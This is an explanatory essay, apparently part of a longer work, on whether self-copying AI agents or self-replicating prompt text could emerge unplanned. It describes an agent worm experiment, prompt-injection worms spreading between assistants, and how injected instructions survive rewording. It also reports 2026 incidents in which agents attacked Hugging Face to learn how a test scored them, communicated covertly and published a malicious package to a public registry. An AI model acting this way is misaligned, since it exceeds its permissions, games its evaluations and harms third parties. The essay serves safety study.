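Copying a language model normally leaves its weights unchanged. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes a program that copies and mutates its weights. A mistake in the program can affect that generation's performance and how it builds its offspring, but only changes to the weights pass to later generations. Here too, researchers supplied the source of variation and the score.

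### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an agent on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small household-type devices. They told it to take over as many machines as it could. It had to find the machines and their flaws itself, and nobody intervened during a run.

In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent and its copies correctly identified flaws on an average of 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and installed a copy on 20.4. The longest chains of copies had seven generations. The preprint reports that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that percentage counts only the machines whose flaws were correctly identified. Of all 33 machines, the worm gained administrator access to 70 per cent and installed a working copy on 62 per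 cent.

The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine and installed no antivirus or other active defences. They also built an elaborate harness that divided an attack into phases, kept notes and supplied advice suited to the situation. The worm used an ordinary open language model from 2025, and only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The worm did much better overall because other copies could retry where one failed.

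The model made so many errors when it tried to install copies that the researchers packaged the work into ready-made tools, and with these it succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. The copying was therefore designed in advance, much as in a conventional worm, though the model dealt with problems when the tools failed. The new part was that the worm worked out an attack for each machine, whereas conventional worms carry a fixed set. It also gained full control of three machines with newly disclosed flaws in 41 of 67 attempts, using advice published after the model's training had ended.

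The main runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts, and to save hardware, the researchers ran all copies of the model on a shared pool of their own GPUs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the speeds in the main runs optimistic. In a separate test with real GPUs, the agent installed the model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

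The number of copies grew steadily at first, rather than exponentially as Code Red's had, and then levelled off. The small network may explain this, since the copies reserved targets to avoid duplicating each other's work and soon only hard targets were left.

Several times, the agent changed its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore did not trust the worm's logs and checked each machine independently. If a changed agent passed its new code to its copies, it would create a variant that no person had designed, though the change would hardly be accidental.

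*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. That reading is fair. Segmented networks and timely patching would still have blocked many of the worm's routes.

Anthropic has since tested copying on much weaker hardware. According to The Geek's *ИИ-черви становятся реальностью*, a model with 9 billion weights set itself up on eight of nine types of device, and the researchers ran a model across 15 cheap Android television boxes. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed a full copying cycle, but smaller models kept making mistakes. Anthropic had simplified the break-in for the test. It estimated that one new infection could take more than a day on such devices.

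### Instructions that pass between agents

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published Morris II, the first well-known worm made of instructions to a language model. (This is not the Cohen who wrote the 1983 virus.) It spread between email assistants that search stored mail for relevant messages and add them to the model's input. If those messages included the researchers' text, the model could follow it as an instruction and copy it into an outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant then stored. The researchers wrote the text and chose the assistants, but the worm needed no tools beyond the assistants' existing ability to read and send mail.

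Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that an instruction can copy itself from agent to agent in systems where several agents work on one task and send each other messages. The instruction spread even when the agents did not share all their messages. They also proposed labelling messages that come from other agents, which reduced the spread significantly when combined with existing safeguards.

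Later work studied agents that people use for programming and office tasks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks based on malicious instructions, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spread between different agent products in three-step chains without anyone clicking on anything. It travelled in files that the agents save and later reread.

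The researchers also designed that worm's text to keep working after an agent had summarised or paraphrased it. Prose can change at every step and still have the same effect, whereas model weights usually fail to run unless they arrive intact. The researchers supplied the goal, the text and the method of finding suitable files.

An instruction that agents can copy will not necessarily keep spreading. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that save their own work and look it up for later tasks. The researchers planted content in this store and followed what happened as agents copied it into new work. If later tasks look up each stored copy u times on average, and the agent reproduces it in a share c of those cases, each copy leads to

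R = u × c

further copies. The content dies out if R stays below 1. With c at 50 per cent, for instance, agents have to look up each copy at least twice.

Agents reproduced content they had written themselves at least as readily as content the researchers had planted, and three of the four models tested on this point did so clearly more readily. Whether content died out or persisted therefore depended mainly on how often agents looked up the copies. An operator might have more success changing what agents search than trying to make them more suspicious of what they find.

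### Outside the laboratory

As of late 2026, no public report seems to describe a self-copying agent spreading outside a laboratory. The Geek's account of Anthropic's tests also says that no fully autonomous AI worm exists yet. The closest known program is PROMPTFLUX, the script that uses a model to rewrite itself. Google's analysts found it while it was still in development.

Agents have taken part in real attacks without copying themselves. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic, in which attackers got the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the operations. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found real flaws and escaped from a test environment but did not transfer its weights.

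Someone would have a reasonable chance of noticing a copied agent, because it moves very large files, scans networks and keeps GPUs busy. But Air and colleagues warn that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine wherever people work on machine learning, and that each copy in their tests took only 30 to 60 minutes. Text that passes between email assistants would be much harder to spot, since it would look like ordinary mail.

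## Whether language-model agents could start replicating unplanned

Random damage almost never turns one working program into another, and an ordinary computer does not run a file just because something has copied it. These two obstacles probably explain much of the absence of unplanned replicators in conventional software, and language-model agents weaken both. A replicator might therefore arise without a lucky accident in machine code, either as a sentence that happens to make agents pass it on or as an agent that copies itself because copying helps with its work.

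Guan and colleagues say that patching a fixed set of flaws, the usual defence, does not stop a worm that works out its own attacks. The case that language-model agents have removed the barrier to unplanned replication is strongest on their tolerance of change, and weaker on where the copies would run and who could switch them off.

### Whether a reworded instruction still works

"Send this note to everyone on the project" and "Please make sure the whole team gets this" differ in nearly every character, yet a model would probably act on both the same way. Nobody seems to have measured the neutral fraction of a self-copying instruction, meaning the share of changes that leave it working, but studies have measured how well text survives when models repeatedly rewrite it.

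Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave a model a short brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Each agent rewrote the brief and passed only its rewrite to the next, for six steps. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in all five message formats tested. A small model with 1.5 billion weights kept 61 to 82 per cent, depending on the format.

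A self-copying instruction needs several facts to survive together. Suppose it needs three (what to pass on, to whom, and that the recipient should do the same) and that a chain loses each independently at Zeng's rates. The chance that all three survive six steps is then

0.973³ ≈ 0.92 for the strong model, and 0.612³ ≈ 0.23 for the small model in its worst format.

If half a per cent of random changes to machine code are neutral, the code would survive six of them about once in 64 trillion attempts. The comparison makes text look more robust than it is, because Zeng had told each agent to pass on the complete brief. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make them seem more faithful than they are. An agent doing its own job has no instruction to preserve text from an unknown source.

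In Zeng's test, the strong model's results changed by less than two percentage points when each agent was given the extra task of identifying the most urgent item before passing the brief on. Losses are larger when each agent has to transform what it receives. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, found that small changes in wording and fact accumulated, and that restrictive prompts reduced the distortion without eliminating it.

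Models can also repair a copy that arrives broken. In the Toronto experiment, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, a parent copy changed the worm's code, without being asked to, so that copies that had been crashing could run. Ordinary malware can't do this, so a damaged Slammer packet that failed to run was lost.

### What a copy would inherit

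For copies to evolve, they must also pass their changes on. Zeng tested this with the small model by replacing one person's name with a plausible wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the format, with no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. A lineage would similarly need accidental changes that last and leave the rest working. But the model could not have worked out the right name from the rest of the brief. Models might well correct a change that made an instruction nonsensical, which would remove some of the variation.

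Whether drift swamps inheritance depends on how large an advantage a variant has. Suppose a variant makes *a* times as many copies per step as its parent, and each step preserves the feature responsible with probability *s*. The variant gains on its parent only if

a × s > 1.

Persistence of 83 per cent over three steps means that *s* is about 0.94 a step, so the variant would need an advantage of a little over 6 per cent. If *s* were about 0.92, the small model's average in its worst format, the variant would need an advantage of about 9 per cent. Both advantages are modest, which suggests that drift would not prevent selection unless agents rewrote text much more freely than Zeng's did.

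Long chains may behave differently. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed texts through 100 AI-to-AI rewrites and describes the process as a filter that shapes content, sometimes in ways that human readers miss or even prefer. Such a filter would push many texts towards features that models tend to keep, whether or not those features helped the texts spread. But *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* points out that current agents keep files between sessions, load their notes back into the model's input, and share message channels. This storage works against drift, because a note that an agent copies verbatim from one file to another doesn't change.

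### What selection would favour

Selection would act on the two factors in the EVOMAL study, how often agents look up a stored copy and how often they then reproduce it. A version of an instruction would have an advantage if it was in a file that agents read at the start of every session, was short enough to survive a summary, or looked like an ordinary project rule that nobody had reason to delete.

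Replication does not require anyone to plan it. Someone might write "keep every line of this file when you start a new one" at the top of a list of project notes, to protect the notes. An agent that follows this instruction also copies the instruction itself. If each file led to 1.2 new ones on average, one file would lead to about 38 in the twentieth round of copying, while a similar file without the sentence might soon lose its notes. Whether this would be an emergent replicator depends on what the writer meant. Sentences like this may well exist already in agents' instruction files, where an operator would probably see them as boilerplate.

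Selection among whole agents would favour those that found more suitable machines and lost fewer copies to shutdown. Copies of one model normally have identical weights, so any inherited differences would have to be in the harness, the prompt or the saved notes. No published work seems to have measured selection among self-copying agents or instructions outside a laboratory.

### Copying as a means to a task

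An agent could start copying itself because its task seemed to require it. For example, if it expected its run to end before the task was done, it might start another copy to finish the work, and that copy would have the same task and the same reason to copy itself. The agent would have designed this replication, although no person had planned it.

OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes how another unplanned behaviour began, in which agents used a server as a message board. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a task that depended on files it could not reach. While trying to get internet access, it accidentally left a file on Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents that came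 across such notes added their own.

Self-copying could begin in the same way, as a by-product of a task that agents cannot complete as intended. But copying an agent is harder than leaving a note, which takes one sentence and a shared folder, because a working copy needs a machine that can run the model. The smaller model that Air and colleagues tested copied itself in a third of its attempts, but it ran on a data-centre GPU, which ordinary office computers do not have.

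The Toronto worm was designed to get around part of this problem by having infected machines without a GPU send their questions to infected machines that had one, so a few powerful hosts could support many weak ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that enough captured GPU hosts might keep such a worm running after defenders had removed the original attacker. But cleaning up the GPU hosts would disable everything that relied on them. Which effect matters more depends on how many poorly protected GPU machines the worm can reach, and there seems to be no published count.

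An unplanned lineage would also lack the Toronto harness, the software Guan and colleagues built to make up for the faults of models small enough for one GPU. The researchers explain that these models lose track of passwords they have found, retry failed attacks and confuse one connection with another. An agent that began copying itself by accident would have only the harness its owner had given it. A larger model would need less help but more hardware, and an agent that used a company's model over the internet would stop when the company cut off its access. These obstacles make an unplanned lineage of complete agents unlikely for now, though cheaper hardware and better small models would reduce them.

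The obstacles to copying a model hardly apply to text that passes between agents, because every recipient already has a working model and somebody else pays to run it. A company could still block its customers' agents from acting on a particular text, but only after noticing it. If a replicator does emerge unplanned among agents, it is therefore more likely to be a passage of text than a copied model.

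### Two incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly isolated from the others. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents found a new message board on Artifactory and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test scored them.

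The investigators had too little time to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught several errors in the agents' analysis and expected that others remained, so their figures are less certain than they look, though the main events agree with OpenAI's account.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a smaller case. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The model found instructions for staff at a made-up company to install a Python package that did not exist, and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it.

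| What spread or persisted | Copied itself | Inherited | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI agents | no, OpenAI started them | some handed notes to others | no |
| The mailbox convention on the board | only through imitation | yes, in at least one traced case | agents chose it because it was useful |
| The habit of leaving messages | no, it came with the model's weights | yes, through training | by training rewards |
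| Credentials and code left on Artifactory | no | later agents reused them | no evidence |
| Mythos 5's package | no sign of it | no | no |

The agents' numbers grew because OpenAI launched more of them and because more of them found the board. Nothing in either account of the break-in suggests that an agent started another agent or copied a model's weights. The closest thing to reproduction was a handover. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent wrote that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the new agent then directed hundreds of agents. It had taken over the founder's project, but it would have been running even without the founder.

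OpenAI reports that the agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers to fetch commands and return results. OpenAI does not describe the program copying itself to other machines. As with Mirai, the program on one machine did not install the program on the next.

The mailbox convention is a harder case. On 9 July an agent made a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently without having seen the first folder, had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded. This time the idea spread. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that inspected another agent's inbox about seven minutes after the inbox appeared and set up its own on the same pattern. They counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

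No person designed this pattern, its copies could inspire more copies, and one version died out while another spread. But the second agent had considered introducing a new convention and posted a note asking others to put their replies in its folder, so it may well have meant the idea to catch on. An inbox also contains no instructions for making another inbox. Agents copied it because it solved their problem, so it is closer to Hamlet's soliloquy than to a worm. The second invention also shows that the same behaviour can easily arise twice, so finding it in many places would not prove that it had spread from one.

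A scheme for signing messages lasted longer. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted the keys that others needed to check their signatures. Agents that found the board later also adopted the scheme, though by then most of the earlier agents had stopped running. The practice had passed from one population to the other through text left on the server.

OpenAI replaced the compromised server on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board, but within two days agents had found a new way to communicate. Some of these agents were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, and that more serious forms of it, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply during one training run.

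This was a kind of selection, and nobody had chosen the behaviour. But agents were rewarded for completing their tasks, so any behaviour that helped with tasks spread, as in a genetic algorithm whose scoring has a loophole. Malware has no comparable route to unplanned replication. If training ever rewarded self-copying in the same way, every agent running on the resulting weights might be inclined to copy itself, even if none had picked up the behaviour from another. An observer could easily mistake this for a behaviour spreading from agent to agent.

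On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Nimda had similarly used back doors left by CodeRedII. In both cases, an earlier population made a later one's work easier, which can happen even if the later one is not descended from the earlier one.

The incident gives mixed evidence on shutdown and logging. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because some outside process had ended them, and the attack faded. A self-sustaining population would have replaced its losses. But shutdown worked before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alert about network scanning, which responders traced to a test run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board.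 The staff on call decided that the run need not stop, and OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July. The agents' messages and reasoning were logged throughout, so the failure was in reading the logs and acting on them.

The agents also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI was testing its own product, however. Even a tendency a hundred times weaker could also matter among millions of agents.

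All 15 systems got Mythos 5's package from the registry, and Anthropic's account does not describe the package publishing anything further. Its hidden code sent one security company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into that company's systems. If the package had used those credentials to publish more infected packages, as Shai-Hulud does, it would have been a worm, but not an emergent one, because a model had designed it.

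Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, and Claude did not copy itself out in any of them. By the rule used earlier for unobserved events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of self-copying is 3 in 141,006, or about one run in 47,000. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Those systems presumably hold the weights, so Claude may have had nothing to copy except its harness and instructions.

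### What would count as a first emergent replicator

A shared model, task or server can make many agents behave oddly at once, so such behaviour would not be enough to show unplanned replication. A convincing case would need most of the following observations.

- Investigators find the earliest version and can show that neither a person nor an agent wrote it in order to spread it.
- Copies of copies go on making copies, in places that the first version never reached.
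- The copies share a pointless detail, such as a misspelling, that agents would not have invented independently.
- Agents with the same model and task but no contact with the text or program do not behave in the same way, and deleting it stops the behaviour in those that do.
- Numbers hold steady or grow after people stop launching agents or feeding them the material.

The mailbox convention may fail the first condition, since an agent seems to have been trying to get others to adopt it, and it meets at most part of the second. The Toronto worm copied itself for up to seven generations, but people designed it to do so. To show that an emergent replicator was also evolving, investigators would need a dated series of variants in which later ones spread faster than earlier ones because of changes that no human or agent had chosen.

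The Hugging Face records suggest that a laboratory could settle most of these points. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, so they could often tell what an agent had read before it acted. Nobody had such records for NPAD or the corrupted CIH. If text moved between different companies' agents, its traces would be in separate logs, and no single company could follow the whole line of descent.
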